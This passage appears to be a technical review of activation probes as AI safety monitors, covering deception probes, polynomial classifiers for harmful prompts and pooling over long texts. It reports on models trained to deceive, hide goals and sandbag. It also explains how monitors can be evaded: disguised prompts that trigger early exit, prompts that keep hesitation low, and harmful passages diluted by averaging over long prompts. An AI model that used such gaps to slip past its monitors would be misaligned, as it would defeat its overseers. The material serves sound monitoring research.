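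A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb by recognising the word, without any information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, then train the same kind of probe on the dataset relabelled with these tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so success on this control task should reflect only the probe's capacity to memorise.

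A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that reaches 97% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones has a selectivity of 27 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer perceptrons (small neural networks) at similar accuracy on parts of speech. The perceptrons were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words.

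Later work questioned what the random-tag control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. A probe can memorise random tags because an activation usually contains information about which word it belongs to.

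A safety monitor can be checked by choosing a shortcut its probe might rely on and measuring how well a probe could do with that shortcut alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position. To measure how well position alone could predict the labels, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

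When harmful and harmless prompts come from several sources, researchers can train a control probe on labels shuffled within each source. Each source keeps its share of harmful prompts, so the control probe can still beat chance by recognising sources. The real probe's margin over the control measures what it finds within sources. But this test works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. A probe that relied on the word "emergency" would pass, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to that word as well as their link to danger.

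### Information the model doesn't use

Even with good labels, a probe establishes only that someone can decode a concept from the activations. The model may not use that information. Three experiments on a direction *d* of length one make the difference concrete:

- **Detecting** scores new activations along *d* and measures the AUROC.
- **Steering** adds or subtracts a multiple of *d* while the model writes. If the behaviour changes, the direction can influence it.
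- **Silencing** removes the part of the activation that lies along *d*, replacing *z* with *z* − (*z*·*d*)*d*. If the behaviour disappears, the model was relying on that part.

A direction can pass a steering test and still fail an ablation test. A strong enough push along a merely correlated direction may change the model's behaviour, while removing that direction leaves the part that the model uses mostly intact.

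A small test posted on a forum in 2026 found directions that detected a behaviour but did not suppress it when removed. It covered two behaviours, refusing requests and flattering the user, in four model families. On Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a version corrected for the largest source of variation within each class cut it by 17 points. This is weak evidence, because the author claims that every direction detected its behaviour well but lists one with an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance, and chose the cutoff for the proposed test using the same data. Even when removing a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may still use that direction, because later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed.

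*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that a direction that detects deception does not necessarily control it. A monitor can work with a direction that the model doesn't use, but that direction can stop correlating with deception without any change in the model's behaviour. A high AUROC is also no reason to expect that suppressing the direction will make a model honest.

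### Concept: who decides what is deception?

A deception probe needs examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Whether a transcript is an example depends on what the model believes and wants, which the transcript doesn't show.

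They compare the problem to judging whether an animal intends to deceive. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect intending anything. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be planning to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog that has learned a habit. A detector that catches this kind of habit may miss a model that reasons about what its reader will believe.

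Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. The MASK benchmark, a widely used test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent, with ramrod posture and a steady voice, gives false assurances. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, most of the models rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. They concede that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

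A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least all the observable evidence of its beliefs. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. But after MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again once the researchers told it to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie, and a probe would be right to score it as honest.

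Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and expect each to help only partly. One is to label examples using a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive. Every example labelled deceptive would then contain such a statement, so a probe that detected only these statements would look like a perfect deception detector. Another is to train a model to hold a secret belief and deny it, but researchers would still have to show that the model holds the belief.

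Cooney and colleagues ran into this last obstacle when they surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. In one check, they gave models trained to conceal the user's gender new tasks in which the gender matters, such as translation. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was male acted accordingly 49% of the time, compared with 60% and 78% for Cooney and colleagues' own models. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, because some acceptable answers do not depend on the gender. Such testing is also unavoidably circular, because verifying a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the test cases can include only lies that some method can expose.

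### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) targets lying, which is simpler than strategic deception. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false, and it takes the model's belief to be what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) gives the benchmark's size as 72,863 responses from four open models, in seven datasets.

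| Dataset | The lie | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A false statement | An instruction to lie |
| Convincing game | A false claim about itself, such as being human | An instruction to convince the user |
| Insider trading | A false report to a manager about a trade | A role as a trading agent that has received a tip |
| Harm-pressure choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous question | A harmful context |
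| Harm-pressure knowledge report | A denial of knowing a hazardous answer | A harmful context |
| Gender secret | A denial of knowing the user's gender | Fine-tuning |
| Soft trigger | A false answer when a trigger appears | Fine-tuning |

The benchmark's standard linear probe is trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and its threshold is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most datasets. On Llama-3.3-70B's reports about its own knowledge, its AUROC was 0.12, where chance is 0.5. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect when the model lied about what it knew either, because a false "I do not know the answer" looks just like a true one in the transcript.

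Al Zami and colleagues found that the wording of the answers explains many of the results on this dataset. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while many honest answers are not. A rule that flags every denial therefore gets an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe that happened to score denials lower than other replies would get about 0.08, so the benchmark probe's AUROC of 0.12 does not necessarily mean that it represents lying backwards.

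One experiment controlled for wording by comparing only replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. A probe for what the model knows was built from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, with the same scripted denials placed after all of them. The probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. On the identical replies, this probe separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

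In terms of the earlier example, this design holds the assertion *a* fixed, so only the belief *b* distinguishes a lie from the truth, and a linear probe can read *b*. On its own, the same probe could not separate lies from truth in a mixture of denials and claims to know, because an honest claim to know has the same *b* as a false denial. The questions may also have provided a cue, since a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time, and 86% in a second set with matched pairs. Six detectors, including combinations of directions, were tested at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model.

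### What a more expressive classifier can repair

The truncated polynomial classifier of Oldfield and colleagues adds products of activation entries to a linear probe, so it can represent −*ab* exactly. This solves the linear probe's problem if the training data contain all four combinations of assertion and belief. If the model believes "yes" in every training example, −*ab* equals −*a* throughout the data, so training does not favor the product. The polynomial classifier can then fail on new data as the linear probe does.

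The tests in *Beyond Liars' Bench* are consistent with this. The researchers trained linear and polynomial probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. On Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.47 for the linear probe and 0.42 for the polynomial one. On Gemma 2 27B, the polynomial probe raised the mean from about 0.50 to about 0.55, which is still close to guessing. Almost all of that gain came from the knowledge reports, where the AUROC rose from 0.35 to 0.54.

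*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from changing the training data. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 types and covers "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. In most training examples, the conversation shows that the statement is false, so the label doesn't depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The earlier answer may be honest or deceptive, and the reply to the follow-up may be true or false, which gives all four combinations from the table at the start of this section.

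Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. After each of an agent's actions, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "Yes" from its score for "No". If the activations represented what the agent says and what it believes only as separate directions, a linear probe's two scores would differ by the same amount for every agent, honest or not, apart from distortions from the sigmoid.

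On most of the larger models, an average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of three richer designs. This is good evidence that these models compute something like the mismatch themselves. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two designs that combine information across tokens and layers scored 0.98. More expressive probes can help, but the varied data had already made a linear probe competitive on most of these models.

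The results also extended to lies that cannot be detected from a transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney and colleagues, who had trained seven of these models, found that their own probes worked poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

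On one model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but the result would also fit a probe that detects the lie only when the text contains a reminder of the behaviour. A more expressive probe could not settle which is correct, because it would be trained on the same labels.

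## Spending more computation on hard inputs: truncated polynomial classifiers

A truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) is a linear probe with optional extra terms built from products of activation entries. An operator can leave out as many of these terms as needed to fit the available computation. Oldfield and colleagues released the method in September 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted a monitor that uses little more computation than a linear probe on easy prompts and does better on hard ones.

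### From a weighted sum to a polynomial

A linear probe has one weight for each activation entry. The degree-2 term of a polynomial has one weight for each pair of entries:

degree-2 term = Σ_i Σ_j *w*_ij *z*_i *z*_j

Degree 3 adds products of three activation entries, degree 4 adds products of four, and so on. A product of two entries can carry information that neither carries alone, such as the mismatch between assertion and belief in a lie.

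The full polynomial is far too large. Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, so the polynomial needs 28.9 million weights for pairs of entries and 155 billion for triples. The triples alone have nearly six times as many weights as Gemma has parameters. Many of these weights are redundant, because a product such as *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ has the same value in all six possible orders, but each order has its own weight.

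Oldfield and colleagues therefore use a compact form from earlier work on polynomial networks. It replaces the degree-*k* term with a sum of *R* powers:

degree-*k* term = λ₁(*u*₁·*z*)^*k* + λ₂(*u*₂·*z*)^*k* + … + λ_R(*u*_R·*z*)^*k*

Each *u* is a vector of 5,376 learned weights, so each *u*·*z* is a weighted sum of the activation, like the score of another linear probe. The monitor raises these sums to the *k*-th power, multiplies each by a learned number λ and adds the results. Raising a sum to a power is what creates the products. With only two entries and *k* = 2,

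(*u*₁*z*₁ + *u*₂*z*₂)² = *u*₁²*z*₁² + 2*u*₁*u*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *u*₂²*z*₂²

and the middle part contains the product of the two entries. The form is symmetric, because every ordering of a product automatically has the same weight.

The rank, *R*, limits how many weighted sums each degree can use. Oldfield and colleagues chose 64 and recommend at least about 32. With a rank of 1, the polynomial often failed to improve on a linear probe, while ranks from 32 to 256 gave similar results.

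At rank 64, each degree above the first needs 64 vectors of 5,376 weights and 64 values of λ, which makes 344,128 parameters. The linear part has 5,376 weights and one constant. A degree-5 classifier therefore has

5,377 + 4 × 344,128 = 1,381,889 parameters.

Without the symmetry, each factor in a product would need its own set of vectors, bringing the total to about 4.8 million parameters. Oldfield and colleagues also trained this version and found that the smaller, symmetric one performed about as well.

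### Training one degree at a time

If all five degrees were trained together, the complete polynomial might work well while its shorter versions did not, because the linear part could learn weights that work only in combination with the other terms. Oldfield and colleagues found that when they trained only the complete polynomial, truncating it gave unreliable classifiers.

Their alternative is to fit the terms in order:

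1. Fit an ordinary linear probe with logistic regression, then freeze its weights.
2. Add the degree-2 term and train only its *u* and λ values, so that the sigmoid of the total score predicts the labels. Freeze these values as well.
3. Repeat this for degrees 3, 4 and 5.

Each new term is trained to correct the errors left by the terms before it. Stopping after degree 1 gives exactly the original linear probe, and a developer can add a sixth degree later without changing how the first five behave. The drawback is that the earlier terms cannot be adjusted to fit the later ones.

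For the main experiments, Oldfield and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens at one layer and rescaled the entries. They trained on 80% of the WildGuardMix training prompts and used the other 20% to choose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the dropout rate (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero). Training fits 1.4 million parameters to about 69,000 prompts, so the choice of penalty matters much more than for a linear probe.

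### A fixed degree or an early exit

An operator can run the trained classifier at the same degree for every prompt. Oldfield and colleagues call this a safety dial, because an operator who wants more protection can raise the degree without training a new monitor.

The alternative is early exit, which lets the amount of computation vary by input. The operator picks a number τ between 0 and 0.5. After adding each degree's term, the monitor applies the sigmoid to the running total and stops if the result is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term. If it reaches degree 5, it returns the full score regardless of its value.

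The table traces two made-up prompts with τ = 0.2. One asks for a pancake recipe, and the other asks for working malware as a detail in a novel.

| Degree | Parameters used so far | Pancake recipe | Malware in a novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,377 | Score −3.5, estimate 0.03: stop | Score 0.4, estimate 0.60: continue |
| 2 | 349,505 | | Score 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, estimate 0.79: continue |
| 3 | 693,633 | | Score 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4, estimate 0.92: stop |

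The monitor needs only the linear probe to classify the recipe. It flags the malware request after computing two more terms, so it doesn't compute degrees 4 and 5.

Every prompt stops after the linear probe at τ = 0.5 and goes through the whole polynomial at τ = 0. Oldfield and colleagues tested seven values from 0 to 0.5. They report that at medium to high values, early exit often matched the full polynomial's accuracy while using "only slightly more net parameters than the linear probe". The increase is slight relative to the full polynomial, which is 257 times the size of the linear probe. If 1% of prompts needed all five degrees and the rest stopped after the linear probe, the average would be about 19,000 parameters per prompt, more than three times the linear probe's 5,377.

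Early exit also can correct the linear probe only when its estimate is near the middle of the range. If someone disguises a harmful request well enough to get an estimate of 0.03, the monitor stops immediately, even if the degree-2 term would have exposed the request. A monitor that evaluates every input to a fixed degree of 2 or more does not have this weakness.

The method relies on roughly accurate probability estimates. Oldfield and colleagues checked this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of harmful prompts. The error was small, rising from 0.007 at degree 1 to 0.018 at degree 5. The estimates can be much worse on unfamiliar data. When they ran the linear probe on ToxicChat, only a third of the prompts with an estimate above 0.5 were toxic according to the dataset's labels. If the estimates had been accurate, at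 least half of those prompts would have been toxic.

Early exit can also work poorly with a strict alarm threshold. The uncertain range is centred on 0.5, which suits a monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5. If an operator raises alarms only above 0.95, to limit false positives, the closest decisions are on prompts that score near 0.95. At τ = 0.2 the monitor would stop on all of those prompts without computing another term. Moving the uncertain range so that it surrounds the alarm threshold would fix this.

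### How much computation early exit saves

Even the full polynomial takes very little computation. Scoring one averaged activation takes about 1.4 million multiplications and additions, while running Gemma on a 200-token prompt takes roughly 5 trillion, nearly four million times as many. Averaging the 200 activations takes about a million additions, and early exit does not reduce that number.

Measured latency also gives little reason to stop early. Oldfield and colleagues timed the polynomial on Gemma's activations against a small neural network of the same size. Both took well under a millisecond for a single prompt, though the neural network was faster. For batches of 1,024 prompts or more, their speeds were similar, and the polynomial was faster when both used 32-bit numbers.

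A service that already runs a 27-billion-parameter model would therefore gain little by skipping the higher degrees. It could compute all five degrees for every prompt and avoid the blind spot. Stopping early makes more sense when the next stage requires a lot of computation, such as running a second language model.

### Accuracy on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on the activations of four language models: Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and the base versions of Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were not trained as chatbots. They compared the TPC with four other classifiers, including a bilinear probe, which uses only products of pairs; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network; and an early-exit MLP, which is deeper and can give an answer after any layer. Both MLPs had about as many parameters as the TPC, so a better score for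 the TPC would not simply reflect its size.

For each model, they tried two layers and kept the one with the higher F1 on the validation set, the 20% of prompts held back from training. The table gives F1 on the separate test set of 1,725 prompts, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Early-exit MLP | TPC, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.39 | 88.86 |
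| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.24 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 87.31 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 83.84 | 84.48 |

The TPC beat the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. It also beat both neural networks on every model, by less than a point. The bilinear probe did better than the TPC on Llama and nearly as well on Gemma, with a quarter of the parameters. For those two models, pairs of entries seem to provide most of the benefit, with degrees 3 to 5 adding little or nothing. A separate test is needed to determine whether gains this small exceed sampling error.

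The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of classifier. The Gemma figures in the table come from layer 32. At layer 40, the linear probe had an F1 of 86.86 and the TPC 88.50, a gap twice as large as at layer 32. Moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raises its F1 by 1.17 points, which closes most of that gap without adding parameters.

A wider search on three Llama models supports this. Oldfield and colleagues trained linear probes and TPCs at six layers of each model. On Llama 3.2 3B, both had their best validation F1 at layer 12, where the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the TPC scored 84.78. The TPC's advantage there is 0.16 points, compared with 1.24 points at layer 16, the layer used in the table. When layers are selected the same way for the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the TPC's advantage is 0.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. It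 is therefore worth trying a linear probe at more layers before using a TPC.

Both probes lose far more F1 between the validation and test sets than the TPC gains over the linear probe. On Gemma, the linear probe's F1 fell from 97.83 on the validation set to 88.03 on the test set, and the TPC's fell from 98.34 to 88.86. The validation prompts are a random part of the training collection, whereas the test prompts form a separate set. Validation gains also did not reliably predict test gains. On Qwen3, the TPC gained 1.85 points over the linear probe on the validation set and almost nothing on the test set, while on gpt-oss it gained 0.76 points on the validation set and 1.35 on the test set.

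Raising the degree does not always raise the score. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that both the TPC and the neural networks often did worse at some intermediate degree or layer than at the previous one. On Gemma, the scores levelled off when they extended the degree to 10. An operator using the safety dial should therefore measure performance at each setting rather than assume that a higher one is safer.

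In an earlier abstract, Oldfield and colleagues presented BeaverTails, another safety dataset, as a second main test. They gave it a minor role in the final paper because its labels apply to a question and answer together, so the labels only roughly indicate whether the question was harmful.

### Which harmful prompts benefit

A small average gain can include larger gains for particular kinds of harm. Oldfield and colleagues broke down the test accuracy for Gemma at layer 40 by category, and the table shows some of these categories.

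| Category | Linear probe | TPC, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private information about individuals | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| Assistance with fraud | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Copyright violations | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Sexual content | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Harmless prompts | 93.4% | 93.5% |

The polynomial improved most on stereotypes and private information, the categories where the linear probe did worst. Harm in these categories may depend on how parts of a prompt combine. For example, a street address is harmless in a question about a restaurant but not in one about an ex-partner. Accuracy on harmless prompts barely changed, so the polynomial didn't catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts overall.

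The categories are small, however. The percentages are consistent with 81 prompts about private information and 76 about stereotypes, so the improvements would amount to eight and seven more prompts caught. Oldfield and colleagues also give this breakdown only for layer 40, where the linear probe is weaker than at layer 32, so a linear probe at a better layer might have caught some of the same prompts.

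At a threshold of 0.5, both monitors flag about 6.5% of harmless prompts, or 65,000 in a million, which is far too many for practical use. An operator would need a much higher threshold, and Oldfield and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts the TPC catches at a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%.

### Results on other datasets

The best evidence for the TPC comes from prompts outside WildGuardMix. Oldfield and colleagues ran the layer-40 Gemma monitors, without retraining, on ToxicChat and on OpenAI-Moderation, a set of 1,680 texts, about 31% of them harmful. The results are percentages at a threshold of 0.5.

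| Dataset | Monitor | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear probe | 32.76 | 78.69 | 12.53 | 46.27 |
| ToxicChat | Early-exit MLP | 38.95 | 82.79 | 10.07 | 52.97 |
| ToxicChat | TPC | 44.40 | 82.24 | 7.99 | 57.66 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | Linear probe | 54.13 | 85.44 | 32.64 | 66.27 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | Early-exit MLP | 53.98 | 89.66 | 34.46 | 67.39 |
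| OpenAI-Moderation | TPC | 55.95 | 90.04 | 31.95 | 69.02 |

The 11.4-point gain on ToxicChat is about seven times the gain on WildGuardMix's own test set at the same layer. On ToxicChat, the linear probe caught 288 of the 366 toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 591 non-toxic prompts. The TPC caught 301 and wrongly flagged 377.

The TPC caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms, so changing the probe's threshold could not have matched that result. Lowering the threshold to catch as many toxic prompts as the TPC would have added to the probe's 591 false alarms, and raising it to remove false alarms would have made the probe miss more toxic prompts. The TPC was also better on both counts on OpenAI-Moderation, by a smaller margin.

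Precision was low for every monitor, and on ToxicChat more than half of the TPC's alarms were false. The difference in labelling standards affects the TPC as well, because a richer classifier cannot learn a standard that its training data don't contain. Oldfield and colleagues picked their examples of this difference by hand, so it is unclear what share of the false alarms it explains.

The linear probe caught 198 of 200 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse. The early-exit MLP caught 199 and the TPC caught all 200. The linear probe's score left the other monitors almost no room for improvement. The set includes no harmless prompts, so it can't measure false alarms.

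These transfer results all come from one layer of one model, with no figures for how much they vary between training runs. Polynomial probes also performed little or no better than linear ones in the lie-detection tests of *Beyond Liars' Bench*.

### Comparison with language models

At layer 40 of Gemma, the linear probe already scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini, and the TPC extended the lead over every language model that Oldfield and colleagues tried as a monitor. The other models were Llama Guard 3, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (F1 of 83.24), OpenAI's o3-mini (82.03) and Google's safety model ShieldGemma (69.90, even at the best possible threshold).

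This is weak evidence that the TPC is better at judging harm, because only the probes had been trained on WildGuardMix. Oldfield and colleagues also did little to tune the language models' prompt. They instructed the models to be strict and to label questions about hacking or weapons harmful even if they seemed to come from curiosity, which could easily produce false alarms on WildGuardMix's harmless prompts. The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

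### Tracing a score to pairs of entries

Anyone reviewing an alarm may want to know what caused it. For a linear probe, entry *i* contributes exactly *w*_i*z*_i to the score. The degree-2 term allows a similar calculation for a pair of different entries *i* and *j*:

contribution = 2*z*_i*z*_j(λ₁*u*_1i*u*_1j + λ₂*u*_2i*u*_2j + … + λ₆₄*u*_64i*u*_64j)

The factor of 2 arises because the pair occurs in both orders. A neural network has no such formula because its output does not split into separate contributions from pairs of inputs. Oldfield and colleagues consider this formula an important advantage of the polynomial.

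The paper's own example shows how little a reviewer would learn. When Gemma was given the prompt "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb", the degree-2 classifier returned a score of 18.11, which corresponds to near certainty that the prompt is harmful. The pairs that raised the score most included entry 4830 with entry 2483 and entry 4830 with entry 4916, which each added 0.005. There are more than 14 million pairs, and nobody knows what entry 4830 represents, if it represents anything on its own.

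Oldfield and colleagues accept that these explanations are hard to read. They suggest building the polynomial on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activation entries, or penalising the classifier so that it uses only a few pairs, but they haven't tested either idea. A contribution such as "explosives × request for instructions" would be far more useful. Even a readable explanation would describe only how the monitor computes its score, because the language model may not use that product.

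### Untested uses and a successor

Oldfield and colleagues tested harmful prompts, representing each prompt by its average activation. They did not test harmful answers or train TPCs on small datasets, where they expect overfitting to require stronger regularisation. The lack of small-dataset tests matters for deception probes, which are often trained on only about a thousand examples. No independent group seems to have repeated the WildGuardMix experiment.

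The closest successor is *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for diffusion language models that Oldfield co-authored. A diffusion language model starts its answer as a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each of many steps, rather than writing from left to right. It recomputes the activations for the whole text at every step, so a linear probe can score the same prompt each time.

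Liu and colleagues count the steps at which the linear probe's score falls within a small margin of the decision boundary, which they call hesitation. On prompts with at least one such step, the probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower than on the rest. The F1 gap between prompts with no hesitation and those with the most reached about 30 points. If the count exceeds a limit, a larger probe classifies the prompt using the activations from the hesitant stretch. Otherwise, the linear probe classifies it by a majority vote over the steps.

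On WildGuardMix, this monitor beat the best linear probe by 1.5 to 4.1 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts) on four diffusion models, while using at most 550,000 parameters per prompt on average. Because of this metric, the results are not comparable with the TPC results, and Liu and colleagues didn't include a TPC among their eight baselines. Their experiment therefore supports early exit in general but doesn't show which of the two designs is better.

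Part of the larger gain may come from a difference in training. Every term in a TPC learns from all the training prompts, including those the linear probe already classifies easily. Liu and colleagues train the larger probe only on prompts where the linear probe is uncertain. On one model, averaged over two datasets, this selective training alone added 0.5 to 1.0 points. Sending only the uncertain prompts to the larger probe added about one point, and the two together added 2.2 to 2.5. The higher-degree terms of a TPC could also be trained selectively.

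The apparent advantage of probes over language models disappeared once both had the same training data. After fine-tuning on WildGuardMix, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 89.9 on that dataset, about the same as the new monitor on most of the diffusion models. On ToxicChat, without further training, it scored 80.4, while the new monitor scored between 71.6 and 75.3.

Early exit is vulnerable to deliberate evasion in this design too. On WildGuardMix, 64% to 88% of the prompts that reached the larger probe were adversarial, compared with 47% of the whole dataset, so hesitation does pick out many disguised requests. But Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a prompt that keeps hesitation low and so never reaches the larger probe.

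## Combining scores over a long prompt or a growing answer

Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial classifier scores the average of a prompt's activations. In a prompt of a few hundred tokens, a harmful request usually takes up enough of the text to affect that average. But Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a short request has almost no effect on an average over that many. Higher-degree terms can't recover the lost information because the monitor computes them from the same average.

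### How averaging dilutes a harmful passage

Suppose a linear probe gives every token in a harmful passage a score of +5 and every other token a score of −1, and the operator raises an alarm when the average is above zero. If the passage has 20 tokens and the whole text has *n*, the average is

(20 × 5 − (*n* − 20)) / *n* = (120 − *n*) / *n*

This average is positive only while the text is shorter than 120 tokens. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.99988, compared with −1 for a prompt with no harmful passage. No threshold could reliably separate the two prompts, because the averages of real harmless prompts vary by far more than 0.00012.

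The example assumes that the harmful passage doesn't affect other tokens' scores. In a real model, later tokens can attend to the passage, which may raise their scores. In Google's tests on Gemini, any such effect was far too small to prevent dilution.

### How the maximum multiplies false alarms

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability one in a million, and tokens are independent, a harmless text of a million tokens sets off an alarm with probability

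1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A threshold that works well on short prompts can therefore fail completely on long ones. In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which lowers this chance. If false alarms always came in runs of ten tokens, it would fall to about 10%, which is still far too high for a service with many long prompts.

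A monitor that can interrupt an answer at any point in practice uses the maximum score across tokens, however it computes each score. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several such monitors and counts an answer as flagged if the monitor triggers at any token.

The maximum is especially risky for a probe that was not trained with it. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested a probe that normally reads only the final token of a prompt. On Llama, Mistral and OLMo 3 models, many of the jailbreaks it missed contained a harmful request that the probe had scored highly at earlier tokens, but the score fell sharply by the end. Taking the maximum over the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt from XSTest, a collection used to check for needless refusals. On Llama, the XSTest prompts' scores averaged 0.229 at the final token, while their maximum scores averaged 0.998.

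Part of the problem is that training labels usually apply to a whole text and, as *ADTGuard* (2026) points out, don't specify the risk of each token. Training a probe on the average of its token scores constrains only that average, so some tokens in harmless text can score very high as long as others offset them.

The maximum can still work better when the clues are scattered through a long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting invented facts in long answers. Max pooling had the highest mean AUROC for all three models at both length limits. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 0.081 at a limit of 256 tokens to 0.121 at 1,024. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would produce as answers get longer.

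### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Several pooling rules try to respond to a short harmful passage without responding to every stray high score.

**Exponential moving average.** This rule needs no training beyond that of a mean-pooled linear probe. As a formula, with *s*_t as the probe's score for token *t* and *m*₀ = 0, the average is

*m*_t = α*s*_t + (1 − α)*m*_{t−1}

The text's score is the highest value of *m*_t. Kramár and colleagues use an α of 0.5, which gives the seven latest tokens more than 99% of the weight in the average.

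The other rules they tested first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a vector *y*_t. Each of several "heads" then uses its own two learned vectors, *q* and *v*, to compute *a*_t = *q*·*y*_t, which sets the token's weight, and *c*_t = *v*·*y*_t, which is the token's value.

**Attention.** Each head works like the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues:

Σ_t e^(*a*_t) *c*_t / Σ_t e^(*a*_t)

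The probe adds up the results of its heads.

**MultiMax.** Each head takes its highest value, max_t *c*_t, and the probe adds these up. Different heads can pick different tokens.

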